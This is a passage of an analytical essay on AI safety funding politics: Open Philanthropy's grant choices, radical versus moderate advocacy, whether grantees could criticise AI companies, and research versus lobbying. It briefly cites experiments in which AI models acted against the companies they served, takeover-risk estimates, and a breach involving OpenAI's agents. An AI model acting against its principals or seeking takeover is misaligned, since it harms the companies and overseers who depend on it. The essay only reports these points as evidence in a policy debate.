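Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2024 post that people in AI safety relied too much on the idea that radical proposals shift the Overton window. He said such proposals can also make their supporters, their allies and nearby proposals look unreasonable. He thought the image of a window hid this risk, since people who try to open a window rarely close it by accident. In his view, busy policymakers judge ideas quickly by whether credible people agree on them, so they may remember only that people concerned about AI safety make strange demands. In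 his experience, effective people in Washington tended to look for small wins that were good in themselves and made the next step smaller. He acknowledged that the best mix might include both approaches, and asked for better evidence.

Levin was giving his own opinion, not announcing a funding policy. But he gave the clearest public explanation from inside Open Philanthropy of why someone who feared AI might not want to fund a pause campaign, and his explanation doesn't depend on loyalty to Anthropic.

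His objection can matter even if a pause would be much better than a modest law. If a pause would reduce the risk ten times as much as the law, a one-point fall in the law's chance of passing would cancel out the benefit of a campaign that raised the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure changes that small, so people on both sides rely on their general sense of how politics works.

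Muehlhauser was friendlier to campaigning. He thought loud public argument deserved encouragement, but that quieter work had produced most of the concrete progress. Quieter work had also received most of the money, so we can't infer from its better record what campaigners would have achieved with similar budgets.

Experiments on other movements provide some of the evidence Levin wanted. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group whose aims and methods varied. When the second group used radical methods, such as destroying property, people saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Radical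 aims did not have this effect.

A study of a real protest found a similar result. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and without a comparison group the survey can't rule out other causes.

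These studies help PauseAI's case less than they first appear to, because the benefit in the experiments came from radical methods, and PauseAI pairs a radical demand with peaceful, legal methods. On that evidence, Stop AI would be more likely than PauseAI to make other groups look moderate. But the experiments don't support Levin's fear either, because radical aims alone did not reduce support for the moderate group.

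The findings may also not apply to the people Levin was worried about, congressional staff with ten minutes to judge a proposal, because the participants were members of the public. Moderate groups can gain from the contrast with radicals only if people can tell the two apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, but even forum users who followed AI safety closely were still blaming PauseAI for things Stop AI had done.

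### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Reporters soon found that he had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and they questioned both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

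PauseAI told Goldman that he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began. She pointed out that the server belonged to the international group and was separate from her own organisation's channels. She also said that PauseAI vetted its volunteers and had always prohibited violence.

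The previous November, OpenAI told staff to shelter in its offices after callers warned police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to kill people there. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed him and its other co-founder in 2025 and was committed to nonviolence.

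Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research David Sacks had used against Open Philanthropy, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people even if nobody called for violence. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that ask for regulation or a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment. One of Stop AI's leaders argued that nonviolent organising gave people an alternative to violence.

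This episode happened after Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down in 2023, but it shows the kind of harm Moskovitz feared after his experience with the San Francisco district attorney. PauseAI had to answer for a stranger who used its chat server, and an article about the attack named the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest funder. If Good Ventures had been funding PauseAI, the article would probably have named Moskovitz instead.

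## Whether grantees could criticise AI companies

Good Ventures could refuse to pay for protests outside AI companies and still leave its grantees free to criticise them. People disagree about whether it did, partly because they have different kinds of criticism in mind. From mildest to harshest, a group might:

1. fault one safety practice, such as releasing a model before the company has finished testing it
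2. oppose the company's lobbying, for example by backing a bill it wants to kill
3. call the company harmful, meaning that the world would be better off without it
4. demand that it stop training more powerful models
5. campaign against it in public, with protests or advertising

A think tank could criticise AI companies' testing for years without ever telling one of them to stop developing AI. A funder's claim that its grantees criticise AI companies and a campaigner's claim that none of them will attack one could therefore both be true.

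### Dickens's complaint and Habryka's milder one

Michael Dickens, the PauseAI US donor, started the 2024 argument with a short comment on LessWrong. A year earlier, he had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for careful analysis of where to give. Now he felt people couldn't trust it on AI safety, though he thought its work on other causes was probably still good. He wrote that it was reluctant to do anything to stop the companies he believed were hastening human extinction, or to fund anyone who tried. He suspected this was partly because its staff had friends at Anthropic and Moskovitz had invested in the company.

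Dickens gave this as his impression and did not cite a specific grant or refusal. His complaint was about funding for the harshest criticism. He wanted someone to pay for efforts to stop the companies, and a critique of their testing would not have satisfied him.

Habryka was replying to Dickens when he listed the groups that could no longer get funding. He thought the problems went well beyond AI companies, but on the companies themselves he was milder than Dickens. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Habryka thought this had destroyed Open Philanthropy's relationship with OpenAI, so Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left to protect there and was "pretty OK" with people criticising the company.

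He thought criticising Anthropic was "slightly risky", depending on how a group did it. Telling Anthropic that it was harmful to the world, or that it should really stop, would count against the group, but it was fine to mix praise with criticism and avoid a controversial overall verdict. He also said that Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about this, and that its concern for reputation was doing more damage in other areas.

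Habryka had little reason to go easy on the funder, so his concessions are stronger evidence here than his accusations. If he was right, a grantee in 2024 could fault any company's practices and say almost anything about OpenAI, and ran a small risk only if it condemned Anthropic outright. But he was guessing at the preferences of people he didn't work with, and he gave no example of a group that had lost funding for such criticism.

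### Muehlhauser's reply

In his November 2024 post about misconceptions, Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity" and that their safety and security precautions were inadequate. He wanted people to criticise specific reckless behaviour, and to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He said that several grantees regularly criticised the companies in their official communications, as did many senior people who worked for grantees, but he thought this happened too rarely. He also said that groups his team had directed money to regularly backed policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

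Muehlhauser's opening statement comes close to calling the AI companies harmful, so it is hard to believe he would turn down an applicant just for being rude about a company's safety testing. But he was talking about the companies together, and saying "the leading companies are creating enormous risks" is milder than saying "Anthropic should shut down". Habryka's claim was about the second statement, and Muehlhauser doesn't say in his post how his team or Good Ventures would have reacted to it.

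Muehlhauser could not speak for the donor either. In the same discussion, Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. But his best guess was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticising Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic, so a group that wanted to attack the company might reasonably have wondered whether he would take it personally.

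### The list of critical grantees

When a reader asked for examples, Muehlhauser gave what he called a "convenience sample" of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. A colleague had collected it because some people seemed to doubt that such criticism was common. Some entries covered several people, such as a project in which multiple grantees had served as graders and a statement that multiple grantees had signed.

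A reader challenged the list, pointing out that Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, had never named Open Philanthropy as a funder, and that its writer Kelsey Piper seemed to care about being financially independent of it. The colleague checked again and agreed that the entries for Piper and her fellow writer Sigal Samuel were wrong. Muehlhauser offered a similar critical post by a grantee, Matt Reardon, as a replacement.

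The reader also questioned the entry for Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, believing that the center avoided Open Philanthropy's money. Muehlhauser answered that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again, depending on how much more money the center could use. The reader accepted that the center was still taking the money in 2022. The entry was defensible, but a past grant to Neyman's employer is weak evidence of how free he would feel to criticise AI companies if his salary depended on the next grant.

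The errors were honest and quickly corrected. They matter because the two journalists had no grant to lose, so their criticism could not show that grantees felt free to speak.

Even an accurate list would have had a bigger problem, because it would count only the people who spoke. Suppose a funder supports 400 people, and each of them, without fear of the funder, would have a 2 per cent chance of publicly criticising an AI company in any given month. In two years they would make about 190 critical statements. If fear of the funder suppressed nine out of ten of these, about 19 would remain, still enough to make a substantial list.

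The list shows that grantees could make some criticisms of AI companies, which Habryka had never denied. Testing his actual claim would require sorting the statements by company and harshness, seeing whether any grantee had called Anthropic harmful or told it to stop, and then checking what happened to that grantee's next application.

### Blunt warnings to policymakers

The forum user who had wanted to count the Republicans on the staff of "bipartisan" groups made a different, more serious charge in the thread that Dickens started. The user claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risk to policymakers in plain terms.

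If true, this goes beyond declining to fund someone. A group that is refused a grant can look for another donor, but that may not help if the field's biggest funder is also telling people that the group shouldn't be talking to Congress. However, the commenter didn't name any of the efforts or say how they were blocked. "Block" could mean that staff warned other donors off, or that they informally told a founder her plan was a bad idea.

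The commenter set out the funder's probable defence, which was that people often understood either advanced AI or politics but not both. A 24-year-old who tells a senator's staff that AI may kill everyone, but can't say which committee should deal with it, might use up the only meeting that anyone working on AI safety gets in that office. The commenter accepted that some of Open Philanthropy's gatekeeping might have prevented real harm, but thought the funder had misjudged the trade-off overall and lost too many people willing to be explicit about the danger. The blocking had eased over time, either because the funder had changed its mind about direct advocacy or because the advocates had found money elsewhere.

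The commenter also described a culture in which people around Open Philanthropy checked with one another before saying or doing anything, and doing nothing was much safer than acting. As an example, the commenter cited the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, one sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The commenter suspected that it would never have appeared if the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deeply embedded in the funder's circle, because he would first have had to write ten or more pages defending the idea.

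This example is weaker than it looks, because Hendrycks was running one of Open Philanthropy's larger AI grantees at the time. He may have taken the money without joining the social circle, which would support the commenter's point about culture but not a point about funding. The statement was also blunt about the risk without criticising anyone, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

Muehlhauser has since addressed, in another post, the suspicion that people like him soften their language to stay respectable. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone would probably die or be severely disempowered. He was more agnostic once he took other people's views into account. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky mostly to different views of how confident anyone could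 be about poorly understood technology, and much less to social pressure on what they said. So a funder may prefer cautious messengers because it believes the cautious message, though an applicant who is certain of disaster will feel silenced either way.

Some evidence on whether bluntness backfires comes from Britain. ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence, advertises to the public and sends unsolicited emails to politicians. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, recalled that some people warned the group of "downside risks" and advised it to talk about current problems instead. In just over a year, it briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign, which openly discusses extinction.

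That is a good result for an approach that cautious people thought would fail. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was wrong, because Alfour's account does not connect the warnings with Open Philanthropy, and supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that companies oppose. Open Philanthropy's groundwork may also have helped, since the commenter who accused it of blocking people also credited it with starting the careers of several leaders in AI policy, especially in the UK.

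### Steering people towards evaluations

The same commenter thought Open Philanthropy had trusted the companies too much when deciding what people should work on. It had steered a lot of talent towards evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, and towards responsible scaling policies, in which a company voluntarily promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The commenter expected that within a few years people would see this as a mistake that should have been obvious at the time.

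Working with AI companies could reduce criticism of them even if nobody disapproves of it. An evaluator often needs a company's permission to test a model before release, and a group that advises on a company's safety policy needs the company's staff to answer its emails. Both can fault a particular test and keep their access, but they can't easily call for the company to close. If a funder trains many of a field's experts for jobs like these, the experts will tend to write measured criticism, and a count of how often they criticise companies won't include the criticism they avoid making.

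People who test models learn things that protesters can't, and a regulator may take their mild criticism more seriously for that reason. Muehlhauser counted the companies' scaling policies among the concrete progress that dozens of people had made by working quietly for years. The commenter saw a deeper disagreement. Open Philanthropy's staff seemed to think that AI could turn out many ways and that Anthropic might work out how to make it safe, while the commenter thought the companies were in a reckless race and that the priority was to make people understand this. Someone with the first view would choose evaluations over confrontation even with no investments or friendships to protect.

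### What would count as evidence of a chilling effect

Habryka described a chilling effect, in which people avoid work or speech because they expect a funder to dislike it, even though nobody told them to. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would never ask grantees to meet its unspoken standards, because asking could damage its reputation, and that groups that didn't meet them unprompted would get less and less money.

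This makes the charge hard to disprove, but several kinds of evidence could support it:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What has come out |
|---|---|---|
| A grant agreement that limits criticism of companies | An actual rule, which is worse than a chilling effect | None of the critics produced one |
| An offer withdrawn after a group attacked a company | That speaking out had a price | No named case; Elmore's is a refusal with a disputed motive |
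| A grantee who says they dropped a statement for fear of losing money | A chilling effect on that person | Secondhand accounts only |
| Less criticism from funded groups than from similar unfunded ones | A chilling effect across the field, if the groups really are similar | Nobody has published a count |

The secondhand accounts provide little evidence. One forum user had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. Another user asked how, specifically, it had done so. Habryka had the impression that FAR AI, a research group he liked, had been quite unhappy with pressure from Open Philanthropy to train newcomers rather than do what the group saw as important intellectual work. That would show that the funder influenced a grantee's work, but not that it discouraged criticism of companies.

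Moskovitz's admission that his decisions had a chilling effect makes it more plausible that some grantees held back. But he was responding to complaints about the work Good Ventures had dropped, and he did not mention AI companies.

Comparing funded and unfunded groups would be useful, but the results would be easy to misread. If grantees criticised companies half as often as other groups, their grants might have made them hold back. Open Philanthropy may also have chosen milder groups to fund, however, and PauseAI US would have criticised Anthropic harshly whoever funded it. Following the same groups before and after they gained or lost a grant would provide better evidence.

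The Center for AI Safety comes closest to such a case. It published its one-sentence statement while Open Philanthropy was supporting it. In 2026, several years after Moskovitz's money had stopped by Amy Kremer's account, it helped create the more combative Humans First. A chilling effect would produce this sequence, but any group might have become more combative as AI became a bigger political issue and voters grew angrier about it.

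Grantees also have other reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, Akash argued in *Akash's Shortform* that criticism of AI companies is an under-rewarded public good, because everyone benefits when somebody points out a broken commitment, but few people have much incentive to do it. He thought people underestimated the companies' soft power, particularly around San Francisco. Many newcomers to AI safety hope to work for one of the companies, attracted by the influence, salaries and prestige. A young researcher on an Open Philanthropy grant may therefore avoid criticising Anthropic because she wants to work there, rather than because she is worried about her funder.

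Open Philanthropy might still bear some responsibility for that. In the 2024 thread, one participant noted that its website listed only two people who made grants for technical AI safety. Another estimated that it gave around $50 million a year in technical grants, in a field that spent something like $400 million, and said the big AI companies were the main other employers and funders. Both agreed that people often overlooked how limited its technical funding was, and one thought the limited funding had helped the companies become the dominant force among safety researchers. If so, Open Philanthropy may have reduced criticism more by leaving researchers to find jobs at the companies than by frightening the researchers it funded.

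By 2025 the companies and the White House were pressuring critics directly. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or that of billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups told TechCrunch, which published the article, that the allegations were the latest attempt to intimidate Silicon Valley's critics. Any group that softened its tone that autumn had this pressure to worry about as well as its next grant.

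### Who pays for confrontation

The groups that have confronted companies most openly in 2025 and 2026, such as the two PauseAI organisations, have mostly relied on other donors. One of them, Tallinn, has faced the same suspicion as Moskovitz over his stake in Anthropic. He has called it a fair criticism that someone who fears AI should not invest in it, and said he was open to improving his policy.

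Coefficient Giving's grantees have engaged in milder forms of criticism, such as Redwood Research's investigation of the breach involving OpenAI's agents. Investigating one incident is close to faulting one safety practice, which even Habryka thought grantees could do safely, and OpenAI was the company he thought people could criticise freely. A grantee publicly telling Anthropic to stop would be a much better test of whether grantees can criticise AI companies.

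Muehlhauser suggested in 2024 that some organisations might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. This is sensible advice for a group that criticises Anthropic, because with those donors its director would not have to guess how harsh she could be. But such groups would then be competing for much less money.

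## Whether money should move from research to lobbying

Jason Green-Lowe argued in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), that donors had paid for too many people to study AI policy and too few to promote it. Green-Lowe, who then headed the Center for AI Policy, complained that a funder could welcome every criticism of AI companies and still leave nobody to take it to Congress. The first post was partly an appeal for his own group, which most of the field's institutional donors had turned down, so he stood to gain if readers agreed.

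His argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies take risks because of their incentives. A company that releases a dangerous model keeps most of the profit and shares the harm with everyone else. People already understand this, so more knowledge won't fix it.
2. Good policy ideas don't spread by themselves, because companies fight them and lawmakers are too busy to notice them.
3. Many good proposals already exist with nobody to promote them. Green-Lowe called them orphaned policies.
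4. Time is short, since superintelligence may arrive within years and laws take years to pass.
5. So donors should move money and people from governance research to advocacy now.

He did not object to technical research. He expected engineers to adopt a useful safety technique soon after somebody invented it, because they want AI systems that follow instructions. A company that would lose money under a new law has no such reason to cooperate.

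Green-Lowe estimated how little time a congressional aide has for each AI proposal. An aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each area. If technology is one area with 20 topics, and AI is one topic with 25 competing proposals, each proposal gets an hour a year. Allowing for interruptions, he put the actual time at 20 or 30 minutes. His own meetings suggested that many offices lacked basic knowledge. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a district office asked him for something to explain what a data center is.

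His timetable was also discouraging. A bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might change companies' behavior by October 2027. Nobody had that support, and he thought building a mass movement might take three years, so he considered 2030 more realistic.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 to one. He used organisations' websites and some LinkedIn pages, and sorted people mainly by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while communications directors and government relations staff counted as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did.

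He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical researchers, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who wanted companies to make all the decisions about AI. Three other omissions are large enough to test: the ten staff of his own group, who he expected would soon need other jobs; the 22 at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; and 64 researchers at three British groups whose work he thought was relevant to American policy.

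| Rule | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add the British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Treat a tenth of researchers' time as advocacy, half as effective as a professional's | 182.3 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Treat a quarter of their time as advocacy, fully as effective | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

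Adjusting for the omissions still leaves at least three researchers for every advocate. How researchers spend their time matters much more. Green-Lowe suggested the ten per cent figure himself and called it generous, but if think tank fellows in Washington spend a quarter of their week briefing congressional staff, and do it as well as lobbyists, most of the gap disappears. Nobody has measured this. Most readers also can't check how Green-Lowe sorted people, because he shared his list of names only case by case, as many groups prefer a low profile. Still, about 73 of the people he counted as researchers would actually have to be advocates for the two groups to be equal.

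A lopsided ratio of researchers to advocates isn't necessarily wrong. Green-Lowe thought that most governance research was useful only if it helped advocates. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can save 1,000 builders a lot of work, but five surveyors and one carpenter can't build many houses. He also described the value of the field's work as roughly *Q* × *P*, the quality of its ideas times the power of its advocacy.

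If *Q* and *P* each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, the best split is half and half. His 258 people would then achieve about 48 per cent more than they do at 3.6 to one. But Green-Lowe wanted more advocates than researchers, which also requires believing that new research adds less than it used to because the best ideas have already been written down. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and outside audits, but less obvious for something like checking whether two rival countries are complying with an AI treaty.

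The surveyor comparison also leaves out readers who can use a good paper without an advocate's help, such as an official writing a testing standard. But advocates could keep using existing papers for some time, which supports Green-Lowe's case.

### Whether advocacy can backfire

Green-Lowe thought advocates could easily avoid doing harm by staying calm, listening and being polite, and that about four hours of training would teach most of them to avoid partisan language. A commenter on LessWrong gave an example in which politeness hadn't been enough. Advocates had taken technocratic proposals to the Biden administration, which adopted some of them, and the commenter thought this alone had created lasting Republican opposition to an issue that had been fairly neutral.

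Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last, but he agreed that the push for Biden's executive order on AI had been careless. He said the order could have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, and that going around Congress had tended to make later laws harder to pass. He would have insisted on public support from both parties first. He thus accepted that skilled advocates can set back their own cause, and ended by defending the narrower claim that bipartisan advocacy is harmless. That claim is more convincing, but relying on bipartisan advocacy rules out some of the fastest ways to get a policy adopted, and he thought speed was essential.

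Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, worried that if even California couldn't enact a fairly minimal safety bill, lawmakers elsewhere might decide that the case for one was weak. Green-Lowe replied that companies would fight a serious bill whenever it appeared. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and a bill takes months to pass, so at least one of them would notice. This is a good argument against waiting in the hope of avoiding opposition, but a weaker one against building a larger coalition first. Green-Lowe also argued, however, that people learn to win political fights mostly by taking part in them.

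Lobbying can also do harm if it gets a bad law passed. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, thinks that a bias towards action locks in poor rules. Green-Lowe answered this kind of worry by estimating that his group's model bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He weighed that against a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at a deliberately low $1 million per life.

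The estimate holds only if the law reduces the risk. If a badly designed law used up the political will for a better one, and so raised the chance of the same catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the same calculation would give a loss of $1 trillion. Large stakes make it more important to know whether a law would raise or lower the risk, which researchers say they are trying to find out.

### Uncertainty and the case for research first

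In November 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues at Open Philanthropy were very uncertain about how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were worst, when they might arrive and what would help. He said most of their AI funding had therefore gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than to advocacy for specific measures. They did fund groups that advocated policies, but those groups often disagreed, and some wanted nearly opposite things.

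Green-Lowe thought this caution was out of date. In 2021 Muehlhauser had seen no consensus even on whether speeding up AI was good or bad, but by 2023 he had a list of policies that he "tentatively" thought would help. Green-Lowe argued that by 2025 funders should be backing such policies firmly, because they could know that some regulation was better than none without knowing whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027 or 2047.

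Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait depends on how soon research could resolve it. Suppose a donor thinks a licensing law has a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Passing it now is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or a fifth of its full benefit. If two years of research would settle the question, the donor could then back the law only if it would do good, so waiting is worth three-fifths of the benefit as long as the law can still pass. Acting now is better only if the donor thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the law could no longer pass after the research. A donor might well believe that if they expect superintelligence in 2028, but probably not if they expect it in 2047.

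This also means that the answer depends on the policy. Few people who worry about AI expect whistleblower protection to make things worse, so a donor needs little further research before paying someone to promote it. A licensing system for the largest models could go wrong in many more ways.

Training people also takes time to produce results. A student who gets a fellowship this year may be advising a senator in five years, which is very useful if Congress is still deciding on AI policy then. In 2026 Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued that many people about to join research groups such as METR and RAND would do more good at organisations that recruit and train others. So at least one of the funder's staff doubted the value of hiring more researchers, but she preferred recruitment and training as the alternative.

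### Whether researchers can become lobbyists

Donors can move money between research and advocacy much faster than people can change jobs. One commenter objected that the two kinds of work need very different talents, but they had been thinking of technical researchers. They agreed with Green-Lowe after he explained that he meant governance researchers.

He had already described much of this difficulty. He wrote that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy dealing with strangers, and that people who choose advanced research rarely are. Yet he wanted as many academic researchers as possible to become advocates. His suggestion to hire from outside the field was more practical. A headhunter costs about 20 per cent of a new employee's salary, and lobbyists with families and mortgages would be more willing to join if donors promised several years of funding instead of six or twelve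 months. He proposed that donors start by doubling or tripling the budget of every existing advocacy group.

At least some experienced people were available. In 2026 a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous six to twelve months. One person's job search is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with a shortage of funded jobs than with a shortage of applicants.

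It is also hard to tell which lobbyists are good. A grantmaker can read a researcher's papers, but much of a lobbyist's work happens in private meetings. A bill may also fail for reasons unrelated to the lobbyist. A commenter who favoured advocacy raised this problem in 2026, and said they liked ControlAI partly because it wrote so much about its work. A funder that wants to judge work carefully will tend to favour research for this reason alone, even if it thinks lobbying is just as valuable.

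### Political will as the bottleneck

In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, made a broader case for advocacy, arguing that political will had become scarcer than ideas because companies and governments weren't using the safety measures they already knew about. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, had given Anthropic its highest score, 35 per cent, but a company that copied every rival's best practice would have scored 59 per cent. Using Green-Lowe's count, he thought the ratio of advocates to researchers should be closer to one to one, or even three to one.

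The SaferAI scores partly support him. The 24 points between 35 and 59 represent practices that some company had already adopted, so a lack of ideas can't explain why others hadn't. The other 41 points represent things that no company was doing, some of which may need only pressure, while others may need research. Green-Lowe's count was more than a year old by then and left out the conservative groups that had launched in 2026.

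The CeSIA head used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt had tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as it was, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction and that a lot depended on how well governments carried out the agreement. The CeSIA head then changed the 7 per cent figure to 19 per cent.

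Even with the corrected figures, a donor can't work out what advocacy is worth, because the figures compare a world with an agreement to a world without one and don't measure how much advocacy raises the chance of an agreement. If $10 million of advocacy raised that chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would lower the risk of takeover by 0.026 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the true effect is ten times larger or close to zero.

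Other readers questioned the claim that the field already knew what to do. The essay quoted Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, as saying that a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem. One commenter recalled that Shlegeris had been talking about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Another doubted that current best practices were sufficient and thought that only researchers outside the top tier should consider switching. The CeSIA head agreed that nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, but said companies should apply the known measures anyway, partly because incident reports and tests would show whether the measures were enough.

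When he describes his own work, he gives research more credit than his main claim suggests. In all his presentations to policymakers, he used a paper on experiments in which AI models acted against the companies they were supposed to work for. He also thought Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the company's meeting with the White House afterwards may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil society groups combined.

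But he had also seen that such events achieve little by themselves. After Mythos, the officials he met worried only about hacking, and some asked whether it was just hype. He cited a study of doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, in which ten minutes of talking changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concluded that officials needed to hear the case many times from different people. A sceptic could use the same result to argue that persuasion is a slow and expensive way to change policy.

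### Three grants out of 158

Another 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum urged donors to stop giving to AI safety research. Its author tried to work out how much the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was spending on advocacy, and found only three grants for policy work among 158 AI grants it listed for 2025. They went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Training for Good, which ran a policy fellowship. None of the three could do much lobbying. By contrast, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, had received nearly $40 million.

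A commenter quickly showed that the count was too low. The grants above $1 million alone included five more:

- the Oxford AI Governance Initiative
- Global Shield, for advocacy on global catastrophic risks
- the Center for a New American Security
- GovAI
- the Tarbell Center

The author had searched for the word "policy" and conceded that the method was not robust. The five additions bring the total to eight, about 5 per cent of the list. This is still a minimum, because the commenter thought there might be others and the list showed only "featured" grants.

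The author replied that the search had mainly been for grants to 501(c)(4) groups, and that all five additions seemed to be charities. This is a fair point about lobbying, but the original count covered policy work in general, and Global Shield's grant was explicitly for advocacy. A count of grants also leaves out their size, so it can't show how Coefficient Giving divided its money.

The author did find one earlier grant to a 501(c)(4). In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that presses for rules on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* calls it an advocacy organisation. Because the grant is for general support, the group can decide how much of it to spend on lobbying. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the similarly named Center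 for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI issues, policy research and education, according to *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*.

These grants show that Open Philanthropy did pay for some AI advocacy. But they were small compared with its research grants, and its later grant to Redwood was six times the size of the two combined.

### $310,000 against $100 million

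The essay put the AI industry's federal lobbying for 2025 at more than $100 million. It compared this with $310,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the largest 501(c)(4) working on AI safety.

This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a whole industry with one organisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and others were lobbying too. The industry's spending also covered many subjects unrelated to catastrophic risk. The essay cited almost $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related issues in nine months, and $36 million that eight large technology companies spent on all their federal lobbying in six months. But even if safety groups together had spent ten times as much as the Action Fund, the industry would still have outspent them by more than 30 to one.

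The defeat of the GAIN AI Act shows why money for lobbying might have mattered. The act would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it. By then, its supporters needed allies in the negotiations much more than further research on chip exports.

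The author also wrote that grantmakers were already struggling to spend the money they had. If that is right, Coefficient Giving could pay for more lobbying without cutting research funding. The choice Green-Lowe described between research and lobbying would then apply mainly to people deciding where to work.

### What a gift costs after tax

The author also worked out how to allow for the tax deduction that donors to a 501(c)(4) give up. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

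- Since 2026, gifts up to 0.5 per cent of income have earned no deduction, so the first $25,000 saves nothing.
- The donor can deduct the other $975,000. At 35 per cent, the most that the deduction is now worth, this saves $341,250 in federal tax.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The same person could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same cost. The lobbying group would receive about a third less than the charity, so each dollar would have to do about 1.5 times as much good to match it. Someone who earns $3 million and gives only $15,000 gets no deduction, so giving that amount to either group costs the same. State taxes can increase the charity's advantage. The calculation doesn't apply to gifts of shares, which matters for AI company employees who hold much of their wealth in shares.

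This calculation applies to individuals. A foundation can't recover a deduction by choosing a charity over a lobbying group, because its donors claimed their deductions when they gave it the money.

### What the law allows a foundation to fund

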